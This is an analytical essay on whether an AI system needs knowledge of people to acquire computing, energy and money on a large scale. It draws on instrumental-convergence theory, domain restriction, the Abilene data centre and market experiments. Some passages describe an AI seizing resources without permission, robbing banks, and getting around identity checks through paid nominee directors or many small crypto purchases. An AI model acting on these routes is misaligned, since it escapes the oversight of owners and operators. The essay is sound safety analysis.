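# How much knowledge of human society large-scale resource acquisition requires

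## The question, and what counts as knowing about people

An AI system that pursues a goal in the physical world needs computing power, energy, materials, money or land. Resource acquisition means gaining the use of such things, and AI safety researchers worry about systems that might do this on a large scale without permission. Nearly all of these resources on Earth already belong to someone. People mostly transfer them through markets, firms and laws, which consist of human behavior. Some researchers have proposed making advanced AI safer by keeping it ignorant of people. How much safer this would make it depends partly on how much a system must know about human society to acquire resources on a large scale.

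Suppose a system is expert in physics and engineering but knows nothing about people, because its training data included no history, economics or conversation. It can design a transistor, a turbine or a chip factory. Its operators ask it to search for a material that conducts electricity without loss at room temperature. Checking each candidate takes computing time, so more chips would let it search further, and more chips would need more electricity. The system can work this out from physics and arithmetic, but it can't use physics to work out that the chip factory has a queue of customers, or that someone will disconnect it if it takes electricity from the nearest power line without permission.

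### Why such a system would seek resources

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive towards basic resources, which his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) lists as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). His standard example is a chess robot whose only aim is to win games against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. But this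 robot already knows a good deal about society, including what a bank is.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because having them would raise the agents' chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Even an agent that wanted to make only 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources indefinitely if it gave up nothing to get them, because it could always use more to recheck its count. Bostrom adds that acquisition may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to do it easily or that competes with others of similar power.

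This reasoning requires the agent to have some knowledge of itself, but none of people. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, points out that a system won't see extra computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it does better on more hardware. The same behaviour can also arise in a cruder way. If programmers add hardware and the system's results improve, training may reinforce whatever led to the addition.

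Instrumental convergence supports weaker predictions than its early statements suggest. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates claims that Bostrom's wording combines. Resources may help an agent reach a goal without the agent pursuing them, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but would not rob a bank to get it. The claim that agents would pursue resources so far as to disempower humanity is much stronger still, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's goals as a random draw of its preferences, with no outcome favoured in advance, and asks which options most such agents would choose. On this approach, power is a convergent goal. But many pairs of options, such as a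 power station and a chip factory, cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, and the prediction is firmer for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

The first of Thorstad's gaps is narrow for the materials-search system, because chips and electricity plainly serve its goal. Part of Thorstad's reassurance also does not apply to it. Thorstad responds to the fear that a badly specified goal leads to disaster by observing that language models understand moral norms. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for the correct moral reasons. A language model gets that understanding from human writing, so a system that had never been exposed to any would lack this reason for restraint, whatever other limits its designers had built in.

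*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the argument into mathematics. It divides the universe into *n* regions, each with a state and a fixed rule that gives its next state for every action the agent can take there. The agent's utility is a sum over regions, U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ, and the agent is indifferent to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Suppose the agent has a plan that leaves such a region alone, but the region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that returns the resources it borrows and yields new ones, as building solar panels might. If the lunch borrows only resources the plan leaves idle, the agent can add it without lowering its utility. If the agent can also use the new resources to raise its utility elsewhere, taking them is strictly better. An agent's indifference to the region where people live therefore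 doesn't protect them. In the same model, the agent trades only as long as trade brings in more resources than force or other means.

The proof is sound for the agent it describes, but that agent picks the best of all feasible strategies, so it must already have the rule for every region. If people live in region *i*, their reactions are part of that rule. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this by limiting their claim to what a powerful agent would do if it could find some way to do it. An agent ignorant of people has the same incentive, but the model doesn't show whether it could find a way to act on it.

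### Keeping a system ignorant on purpose

Domain restriction means limiting what an AI system knows or reasons about, for example to physics and engineering, as a safety measure. Designers usually want to leave out human models, which are any parts of the system, built in or learned, that carry information about how people think, choose or behave. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, made the best-known case for leaving them out, chiefly because a system that models people is better able to deceive them. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version called STEM AI, which would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics while its developers inspected its internals to check that it was thinking about nothing else. Arbital describes a looser version, the "behaviorist genie", which is allowed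 to model minds only in an approved, simplified way. Domain restriction is attractive because the system might still design new medicines or materials while being much less able to deceive its operators. Hubinger expects that, in the limit, even without knowledge of people, the best STEM AIs would still have convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, that put them at odds with humans.

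Developers already do something related on a smaller scale when they remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter of this kind for knowledge related to biological weapons, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that developers of the most advanced models increasingly use such filters. It also describes one that caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44 percent of what it removed was on target, and it removed more than 8 percent of the training data. A filter for knowledge of people would have to remove far more, because biological weapons are a narrow subject and people appear in almost everything people write. Every AI agent used for business tasks so far learned from human text, and no trial shows directly what a system ignorant of people would do.

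### Three questions that need separate answers

Discussions of restricted systems tend to conflate what a system could do, what it would need in order to do it, and what it would end up doing.

*Could such a system acquire resources at all?* It could if there is any route from its starting ignorance to control of chips and electricity, including one where it learns about people along the way. A system with no connection to the outside world may have no such route, however clever it is, while one that operates mining machinery has at least the start of one.

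An AI system would have to learn about people before acquiring resources at large scale if every way of getting them required knowing what people want or how they react. The answer may depend on the method. Buying, for example, seems to require less understanding of the seller than bargaining does. Self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that control enough machinery to maintain and multiply themselves if all people vanished, would no longer need suppliers, although it might have needed them to become self-sufficient.

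*Would a system learn about people if it could?* It might do so without needing to, because the knowledge is useful and easy to get, or it might need the knowledge but have no data to get it from. Bostrom gives the standard account of the incentive, in which the value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best decisions made with it, minus the expected result of the best decisions made without it. In the idealised model this value is never negative, and it is zero when the information would change no decision. A system that pays a posted price for electricity gains nothing from knowing why the seller chose that price, unless knowing would let it get a better one. Learning also takes time and storage, and Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own.

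The value of domain restriction depends on whether a system must learn about people to acquire resources on a large scale and, if so, whether it can and readily would. If it can acquire them without that knowledge, the restriction may still make it a poor liar but does little to prevent acquisition. If it needs the knowledge and can't learn it, the restriction is a real barrier. If it needs the knowledge and would readily learn it, the barrier lasts only as long as the learning takes, and the designers' problem becomes controlling what the system can observe.

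### A scale of knowledge

"Knowing about people" covers everything from a robot's ability to steer around pedestrians to a con artist's skill at deceiving people. The table lists five levels, from least knowledge to most.

| Level | What the system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No representation of people | Nothing that stands for people or their effects | A program that computes how current flows through a transistor design |
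| People as physical regularities | People as things that move and block | A digging machine that treats workers as warm obstacles moving at walking pace |
| Interface knowledge | The rules of a point of exchange, and nothing about who is behind it | A program that reads a price, sends a payment in the right format and receives access to a server |
| Behavioural model | A statistical prediction of what people will do, with no account of why | A forecast that electricity demand will rise at six on a winter evening |
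| Psychological model | People's beliefs, aims and likely reactions, well enough to persuade, bargain with or deceive them | A system that works out that a grid manager fears blackouts more than high prices, and words its offer to suit |

The borders between levels are not sharp. A system that has learned which wording gets customers to pay can influence them with statistics alone, and it is hard to say whether that still counts as a behavioural model. Knowledge at a lower level can also reveal something about a higher one. Kumar and Garrabrant remark that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them, and a price list surely contains more, since it shows what people want and roughly how badly. A behaviorist genie sits on the scale at the behavioural model, or a little above it. Arbital says that one way of building it would need to detect reliably whenever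 the system tries to model a human, including when it models something that humans partly affect. Humans partly affect electricity prices, chip delivery times and most other things a system would have to understand to buy anything.

The ways of getting resources from others require different levels of knowledge about people. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Manipulation requires the highest level, or close to it, almost by definition. Trade might require only interface knowledge, at least for small purchases. Theft is harder to place, because taking something from an unguarded site is a different problem from keeping it after the owner notices.

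*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), an influential argument about dangerous AI, assumes knowledge near the top of the scale. It considers systems with "strategic awareness", whose plans use a reasonably accurate model of what would happen if they gained and kept power over humans and the wider environment. A system expert only in physics might meet the part of that definition about the environment but not the part about humans, so the argument can't settle whether such a system would be dangerous.

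### What "large-scale" means

A single rented server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts and costs tens of dollars an hour. A very large data centre draws up to a gigawatt, as much as 100,000 such servers, and costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip. One percent of the world's electricity is roughly 35 gigawatts. A tenth of a year's output of AI chips would also cost tens of billions of dollars. These figures are only orders of magnitude, but the gaps between them are wide enough that more precision isn't needed.

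Acquisition is large-scale when it takes enough of a resource to matter to a national or world supply. The rented server falls far short of that. Whether the gigawatt data centre qualifies depends on the country, since it would take about a quarter of the electricity that Ireland uses but about a five-hundredth of what the United States uses. One percent of the world's electricity, or a tenth of its chips, is large-scale anywhere. This definition measures what a system controls, whereas Carlsmith's threshold for high-impact power-seeking, more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, measures harm. A system could control a great deal of hardware with the consent of the people who own it and damage nothing.

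The size of an acquisition also affects who reacts to it. Renting one server alters nobody's plans, but an order for a tenth of the world's AI chips delays other customers' orders, raises the prices they pay, and probably draws the attention of export officials and whoever has to supply the electricity. A system with only interface knowledge has no basis for predicting how these people will react.

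## How computing power, energy and materials are obtained today

One example of large-scale resource acquisition is a data centre in Abilene, Texas, that runs OpenAI's models and draws up to 1.2 gigawatts. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI tracks it through satellite images and public filings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts its cost at $31.2 billion and its computing power at about a million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips. The whole world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

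### One data centre, from plan to operation

Builders began clearing the land in Abilene in May 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the last of the site's eight buildings started running around the start of November 2026. Two and a half years is normal for a site of this size. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years between construction and operation. But the agreements that allowed construction to begin had already taken about three years.

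In 2021 Lancium, which develops sites for large users of electricity, began working with the Development Corporation of Abilene, which tries to attract employers to the city. The corporation's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for an economic development award, describes what followed. Lancium brought more than 800 acres inside the city limits, and the city and county each agreed to a temporary cut in property tax for the first time in over a decade. The plan then was for two buildings and 100 permanent jobs. By 2025 it had grown to eight buildings and 400 jobs, so the parties renegotiated the tax cuts and extended them to companies that had since joined. The corporation expects the site to pay the city about $22.6 million a year in property tax, equal to 32 percent of the property tax revenue in the city's 2025 budget.

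Making the deal required knowing that a city council cares about jobs and revenue. But the award entry describes the deal as a set of repeatable steps, such as tying each tax cut to an investment milestone. Award entries are meant to impress, so this one may make the process sound smoother than it was. Still, a system could probably follow such a template without knowing why councils like it, as long as nobody objected.

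In other places people did object to data centres. The developer Edged asked Fort Worth for tax incentives for a data centre costing more than $1 billion, and officials expected the project to bring the city $34.9 million over a decade. The Real Deal's *Fort Worth delays tax incentives for 1b plus data center* (2026) reports that nearly 20 residents spoke against it, mainly over noise and long-term effects, and that the council put off its vote until May 12. The council member who proposed the delay wanted to add conditions on noise and annual reporting. The mayor said the delay reflected a national conversation about data centres more than the quality of this project. If so, a better design would not have prevented the delay, and a developer could have foreseen it only by following public opinion about data centres in general. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centres. When Lancium wanted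 to build in the small town of Turkey, Texas, its chief executive answered questions at a town hall that lasted three and a half hours, according to the Caprock Courier.

Builders can sometimes go ahead without persuading the neighbours. The Abilene site has its own gas-fired power plant, which began under minor permits. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* quotes a former employee of the state's environmental agency saying it grants such permits very quickly, often without the public knowing. The owner of a ranch about 500 yards from the plant said she learned of the project only well after construction had begun, The Texas Tribune reports. Neighbours of another Texas gas plant formally asked for a hearing on its air permit, but the agency refused and issued the permits, according to Inside Climate News' *Developer calls GW Ranch in Pecos County,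 Texas, the largest power project*. A builder might bypass residents deliberately, because it knows what alarms people, or it might simply choose the permit with the shortest form.

#### Electricity

Lancium secured its grid connection early. It told the Texas regulator in a presentation that the utility AEP and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had approved the full 1,200 megawatts. Later applicants face a much longer queue. ERCOT (2026) is tracking requests from large users for more than 438 gigawatts, roughly five times the highest demand its grid has ever met, and nearly 89 percent of that is for data centres. In June 2026 the regulator approved a new process that studies all qualified projects of 75 megawatts or more together, so applicants who knew the old procedure would have had to learn another while they waited. The new rules came out of more than 200 hours of live discussion,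 in workshops that averaged about 500 participants. ERCOT expects to publish the first resulting transmission plan in autumn 2027.

A large electricity user starts by sending the utility an inquiry and a formal request for connection. The utility then studies how the new load would affect the grid, the two sides sign an agreement, and construction of the lines and substations follows. The applicant also has to show that it controls the site and can pay. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a review for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, attributes these requirements to the worry that a utility will build for a customer who never arrives and leave everyone else with the bill. New tariffs for large users increasingly run for 10 to 15 years, and utilities protect themselves by requiring credit ratings, collateral, upfront payments and exit fees. PJM, the largest US grid operator, also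 discounts the requests in its forecasts by the chance that a project will be built, its likely delay and the share of the requested power it will actually use. The grid operator is therefore modelling how applicants behave. An applicant may not need a similar model of the grid operator to fill in the forms, but it does need a credit history, which a newcomer lacks even if it understands electricity well.

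Once a customer is connected to the grid, buying power can be very simple. El Paso Electric's tariff for data centres above 50 megawatts, reproduced by Kahrl and Frick, charges $500 a month per meter, $13.42 per kilowatt of demand in summer, and an energy charge that varies by time of day. A one-gigawatt customer could work out its summer demand charge of $13.4 million with interface knowledge alone.

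Some developers avoid the grid queue by generating their own power. At least three of the seven sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme, which includes Abilene, will do so. Crusoe, the company that built the Abilene data centre on land leased from Lancium, ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and applied for an air permit the next month. It finished 360 megawatts of capacity in January 2026, according to Cleanview. Developers that want to connect a new power plant to the grid join a different queue. According to Berkeley Lab figures summarised by the American Public Power Association, the median wait in 2025 was well over three years for a connection agreement and more than five years to start operating. Of the generating capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025.

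Crusoe could move fast partly because it bought small turbines derived from aircraft engines. Only three companies in the world make large ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). One of them, GE Vernova, has 116 gigawatts of orders and reservations, with deliveries now scheduled for 2031 (Jaffe, 2026). It expected to reach a production rate of about 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026. Of the 116 gigawatts, 63 are slot reservations, in which a buyer pays to hold a place in the production schedule (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). Root's *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030* reports that Maxim Power, a Canadian electricity producer, reserved one turbine by agreeing to a nonrefundable deposit. The two companies will negotiate the price later, so a program that can only read a price and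 send a payment couldn't complete this purchase.

*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the work of the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the wait for electrical transformers at two to three years and for gas turbines at five. It adds that manufacturers are cautious about building new factories. Their caution depends on whether they expect demand to last, so a buyer who wanted faster delivery would have to persuade them that it will.

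#### Money, chips and workers

Lenders financed the Abilene buildings largely because the cloud company Oracle had already signed a long lease on the whole campus. Crusoe (2025) describes a $15 billion joint venture with two investment firms. A group of banks led by JPMorgan Chase lent the venture $7.1 billion for the second phase, four months after a $2.3 billion loan for the first, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). The banks were relying on Oracle to pay rent for many years, and on a court to enforce the lease if it stopped paying.

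Oracle owns the chips and began installing them in June 2025, three months before the first building was fully running. Each building holds up to 50,000 chips. If Epoch AI's total is right and the joint venture paid for the buildings and power, the chips and the equipment around them account for roughly half the cost. That split is uncertain because the Development Corporation gives a higher figure for investment in the site, more than $47 billion.

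About 3,000 people worked on the site each day in early 2025, and Crusoe expected nearly 5,000 at the peak. The finished campus needs only about 400 permanent staff. The project therefore depends on the most people during construction, and Crusoe or its contractors had to recruit, house and direct them.

The table gives the lowest level on the scale of knowledge that might be enough for a buyer to complete each step. These levels are estimates, and the people who did the work in Abilene knew far more than these minimums.

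| Step | Who must agree | Time | Cost | Lowest level that might suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and local approval | Landowner, city, county | About three years before construction in Abilene | Land price, less tax abatements | Behavioural model, or psychological model if residents object |
| Grid connection | Utility, grid operator, regulator | Over a year for the first batch plan in Texas | Deposits, collateral, exit fees | Interface knowledge and a credit history |
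| Power contract | Utility or power company | 10 to 15 years' commitment | Over $13 million in summer demand charges for a gigawatt at El Paso Electric's rate | Interface knowledge |
| Turbines and transformers | Manufacturer, environmental agency | 13 months for Abilene's small turbines, up to five years for large ones | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Interface knowledge for listed goods, more for a reserved slot |
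| Finance | Banks, investors, tenant | Months for each loan | $9.4 billion in loans for Abilene | Psychological model, or a tenant that lenders already trust |
| Chips | Chip maker, export officials | A year or two for high-end memory | Roughly half of $31.2 billion | Interface knowledge for small orders, behavioural model for large ones |
| Staff | Workers, contractors | Throughout construction | About $500 million a year for 5,000 builders at $100,000 each | Interface knowledge if a contractor does the hiring |

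The last row complicates the whole table, because a buyer can often pay someone else to understand people. OpenAI did not have to negotiate with Taylor County for the original campus. It deals with Oracle, which leases from Crusoe, which leases from Lancium, which dealt with the county. *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), Kirkland & Ellis' announcement of its work on one phase of the financing, lists twelve real estate lawyers before the finance lawyers. Somebody in the chain has to know what a county judge wants to hear, but the final customer may not have to. A system with enough money could perhaps get through most of the steps by hiring well. It would still have to tell good contractors from bad ones, and a contractor who realised that the client understood nothing about people could easily take advantage of it.

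Plans also change for reasons that have little to do with construction. OpenAI planned to expand to 2.1 gigawatts in Abilene, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. A rival that had modelled only that site's power supply and soil would not have known the site was about to become available.

### Chips and copper

Advanced chips come from even fewer sellers than turbines do. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits next to the processors. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) includes memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, in its timeline of bottlenecks for data centres.

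A price-taker (a buyer too small to move the market price) can buy a few chips from a reseller or rent them by the hour, and needs to know only the price and how to pay. Large buyers reserve supply long before they need it, often paying up front. When there aren't enough chips for everyone, the maker chooses which customers to supply, and it has reason to favour those it expects to come back. An unknown buyer who wanted a tenth of a year's output could offer more money, but the maker would then have to supply less to customers it hopes to keep.

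Governments can also forbid the sale. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Whether a seller needs a licence can depend on where the chips will go, what the buyer will do with them and where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. These are facts about the sale and the buyer rather than the chip, so a buyer may have to disclose who owns it.

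Copper is relatively easy to buy because it trades on exchanges in standard lots of standard purity. Data centres use it in cables, transformers and cooling equipment. A gigawatt site needs tens of thousands of tonnes, less than one percent of the roughly 23 million tonnes mined worldwide each year. A buyer with a brokerage account can get enough for a data centre without knowing which country the metal came from, because the exchange price reflects what the buyer needs to know about supply.

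A new copper mine typically takes more than 15 years from discovery to production, much of it spent on permits, finance and agreements with the people who live nearby. A company can also lose a mine that is already operating. The Canadian company First Quantum spent about $10 billion on Cobre Panamá, a mine that produced around 1.5 percent of the world's copper. In October 2023 Panama approved a new contract for the mine, and mass protests followed. Protesters in small boats blockaded the port through which the mine received coal for its power station. On November 28 Panama's Supreme Court ruled the contract unconstitutional, and the government ordered the mine to close.

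### Ownership as a relation among people

The ruling removed First Quantum's permission to use the ore, the machinery and the skill of its staff, all of which were unchanged. Lawyers distinguish possession, physical control of a thing, from title, a right to it that others recognise. After the ruling, the company still had people and equipment on the site but could no longer mine.

Philosophers and lawyers have long described property as a relation between people. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that a person's connection to their property depends on conventions rather than nature, and that people keep these conventions because doing so benefits everyone. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave a more exact account, in which one person's claim is the same thing as another person's duty. On this account, "Oracle owns these chips" means, among other things,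 that everyone else has a duty not to take them, so the sentence would describe nothing if nobody else existed.

The chips in the Abilene data centre do calculations for OpenAI, in buildings that Oracle leases on land that Lancium owns. These arrangements are set out in contracts and county records, and could not be discovered by physically examining the site. They hold only as long as courts, registries and neighbours act on them. A system with a complete physical model of the data centre but no representation of people therefore could not represent who owns it.

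A system that only needs calculations might not care about legal title to its working chips, since possession is enough for as long as it lasts. But at large scale, possession depends on other people continuing to supply electricity, gas and spare parts. Kahrl and Frick note that Idaho Power's tariff lets it remotely disconnect one class of large customer for up to 225 hours a year, even if those customers have paid. Title would still be useful to a system indifferent to rights, as evidence that neighbours will stay out and the utility will keep the power on. A behavioural model could predict this without any concept of fairness. But a model built on ordinary years in Panama would probably have missed what happened at the mine in November 2023, because the cause was a political movement that the mine's past output did not reveal.

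### Could software own anything?

To hold title, a buyer has to be a legal person, meaning something the law allows to own property, make contracts and appear in court. Humans and companies are legal persons, but no major legal system treats a computer program as one.

Even routine paperwork requires some knowledge of human society. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025) consists of the forms a consultant sent to the state's environmental agency when the air permits for Abilene's power plant passed to a new owner in June 2025. The new owner must give its legal name and state filing number, agree to be bound by all the permit conditions, and have a named official certify, after "reasonable inquiry", that the information is true. A program could easily fill in every box, but the certification exists so that the state can hold someone responsible if the information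 is false.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law already comes close to letting software own property. Bayern's argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can set most of its rules in a private operating agreement. A person sets up an LLC and writes into the agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. The person transfers property to the company and then resigns as its only member, so the company still owns the property but has no members. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern reads some of these laws as allowing the operating agreement to override that rule. If they don't, two such companies might each become the other's only member. In either case, the company is the legal person that owns the property, and the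 program only makes its decisions.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, replied in 2018 that this misreads the statutes. Legislatures wrote them for companies with members, and Scherer expects courts to interpret them that way. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies without members are possible, and found this alarming because criminals could use them. LoPucki also doubted that states would change their laws to prevent this, because they compete for the fees that companies pay to register. If a company without members caused serious harm, a court seems more likely to follow Scherer's reading. A harmless one might operate for years without anyone asking a court to decide.

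For large purchases the dispute may matter less than it seems, because registering a company is only the first check. A US rule that took effect in 2018 requires banks to identify, for most companies that open an account, at least one individual with significant responsibility for running them, and a company with no people in it has nobody to name. Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that before a software agent can be a counterparty in traditional finance, it has to get through account opening, identity and money-laundering checks, and decisions about who is liable. In Gong's account the legal principal remains a person or an institution, and the software acts on its behalf. AI agents that run shops can likewise operate under a company's name and use its accounts.

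The system could satisfy these checks by paying a person to sign as the company's director, a service that firms in some countries sell openly. That person would then have legal control of everything the system acquires, and could take it or go to the police. The system could accept that risk for a small account without thinking much about the person, but for a multibillion-dollar campus it would need some idea of what would keep them loyal.

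### What a wallet can buy

Cryptographic wallets come closest to allowing property to be held without a person as its owner. A wallet stores a private key, a long secret number, and anyone or anything that has the key can sign transfers that the currency's public ledger will accept. The network checks the signature by arithmetic and does not require a name. Gong expects agents to experiment first in decentralised finance, lending and trading services that run as programs on such ledgers, because these services already deal with addresses that software controls.

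Paying for something can be just as mechanical, requiring almost nothing but interface knowledge. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol called x402, in which an agent requests data or computing from a server, and the server replies with a "payment required" code and machine-readable instructions. The agent pays, repeats the request and receives the data or computing, with no account or prior relationship.

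The known sums exchanged between AI agents are small. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of just over $3 million for transactions between agents on one platform, about a ten-thousandth of the cost of Abilene. But the technology allows much larger transfers. In February 2025 thieves, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the ledger processed their transfers like any others. A system with that much money in a wallet could pay people for work and buy data, software, other digital assets and a lot of rented computing, at least from sellers who don't ask who is paying.

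It could not use the key alone to get a grid connection in Texas, a turbine slot or a construction loan. The providers want to know whether the customer will still be there in ten years, and having a key doesn't show that. Some of the money is also insecure, because the companies that issue the largest stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to the dollar, can freeze the tokens at a given address and have done so at the request of the police. The value of a currency that nobody can freeze still depends on what other people will give for it.

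A wallet is therefore more useful for making many small purchases than for obtaining a single large site. A system could in principle rent a thousand servers from a hundred sellers without going through an identity check. At 10 kilowatts each, those servers would draw 10 megawatts, less than a hundredth of what Abilene draws. The system would need about 120,000 servers to match Abilene, and sellers would probably notice their spare capacity disappearing before it reached that number.

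### Buyers who were all people

Every buyer in this record was a person or an organisation of people, and each used whatever worked. Lancium negotiated with the county because it could, and it had no reason to find out whether a builder that couldn't negotiate would have managed anyway. The record can therefore show that every step involved knowledge of people, but not that every step required it. It also provides little evidence about methods that nobody has had reason to try. Under ERCOT's new rules, a site that generates all its own power and has no grid connection would generally fall outside the queue, though the state might still require it to register. A system that also made its own turbines would not have to wait until 2031 for GE Vernova to supply them, but no purchase record can show whether it could make them.

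## What economic theory says a buyer can leave unknown

The purchase record doesn't show how much of the knowledge buyers used was necessary. Economists have studied a version of this question for decades, and some have found that buyers need surprisingly little. In one experiment, computer programs that bid at random captured about as much of the available gains from trade as human traders did.

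### Prices in place of explanations

The classic argument that buyers can leave much unknown comes from Hayek's (1945) critique of central planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. An economy depends on knowledge scattered among millions of people, much of it about a particular place and moment, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. No planning office could collect it all, but prices let people respond to it without knowing it themselves. Suppose tin becomes scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. Users of tin see a higher price and use less, without needing to know which of these happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the adjustment spreads to people who know nothing about the original cause. Hayek compares a producer to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

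A system that searches for new materials and knows nothing about people could use prices in the same way. It could decide how much electricity and computing time to buy from their prices and its own estimate of what another thousand calculations would be worth. It couldn't work out those prices from physics because, as Hayek points out, the number that expresses a resource's relative importance can't be derived from any property of the resource itself. But it can read them off a screen, which takes only interface knowledge.

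Hayek thought prices alone were not always enough. His claim that a decision-maker need consider only prices applies to "any small change", and prices work less well when they are slow to move. He also counted "knowledge of people, of local conditions, and of special circumstances" as a valuable asset in every walk of life. Even a highly mechanised factory depends on getting roof tiles, stationery and a thousand other things at short notice, and on another supplier stepping in when the usual one fails to deliver.

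### Budgets in place of reasoning

Hayek's tin users respond sensibly to the price. The economist Gary Becker dropped even that assumption in a 1962 article, "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory". People generally buy less of a good when its price rises, and textbooks explain this by assuming that each consumer picks the best combination of goods they can afford. Becker considered consumers who pick at random from everything they can afford. A consumer with income *I* who spends a random share α of it on a good with price *p* buys α*I*/*p* units (Peck 2006). Average purchases therefore equal the average share times *I*/*p*, so they fall as the price rises. If a system divided $100 million at random between chips and electricity, with every split equally likely, it would buy 2,000 chips on average at $25,000 each, and 1,000 at $50,000.

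A single buyer who chooses at random might still buy more chips after the price rises. Becker's result holds reliably only for a large group, where individual errors mostly cancel out. On the supply side, Becker relied on the fact that firms can't lose money forever. In *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), the statistician Cosma Shalizi draws a conclusion Becker would have disliked, which is that these results depend on the institutions that enforce budgets and close failing firms, and hardly at all on how individuals decide.

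A market's demand curve could therefore look normal even if many of its buyers understood nothing, but that wouldn't show whether those buyers got what they wanted. The economist Israel Kirzner also objected in 1962 that someone has to set the prices. According to Econlib's summary, he argued that a market can't reach equilibrium if every participant is a price-taker, so at least some must act with a purpose.

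### Traders that bid at random

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested random choice in a market where the traders do set the prices. They used a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an ask. Most large stock exchanges work this way. Vernon Smith had found in 1962 that people trading under these rules quickly approach the price at which supply equals demand, although none of them knows what it is.

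In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) traces the experiment to a course on program trading. The students, mostly MBA candidates, traded by hand and then wrote programs to trade for them. They found the programming hard and asked for one of their teachers' programs to compete against. Gode and Sunder wrote a strategy in one line of code. Each seller had a private cost and asked for a random amount between that cost and $200. Each buyer had a private value, the most the good was worth to it, and bid a random amount between zero and that value. The program had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to maximise profit. Gode and Sunder called these traders "zero-intelligence". A second version could also trade at a loss.

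They measured allocative efficiency, which is the traders' combined profit as a share of the largest possible total. Traders who avoid losses can still score low, as an example in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) shows. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, the total gain is 15, the largest possible. If each buyer instead trades with the seller whose cost is 1 below the buyer's value, every trade is profitable but the total gain is only 5, an efficiency of 33 percent.

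*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reprints the results for five markets with different costs and values. The figures are percentages.

| Market | Random, losses allowed | Random, no losses | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The random traders that avoided losses beat the humans in three of five markets. Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a programming error and spent months looking for it.

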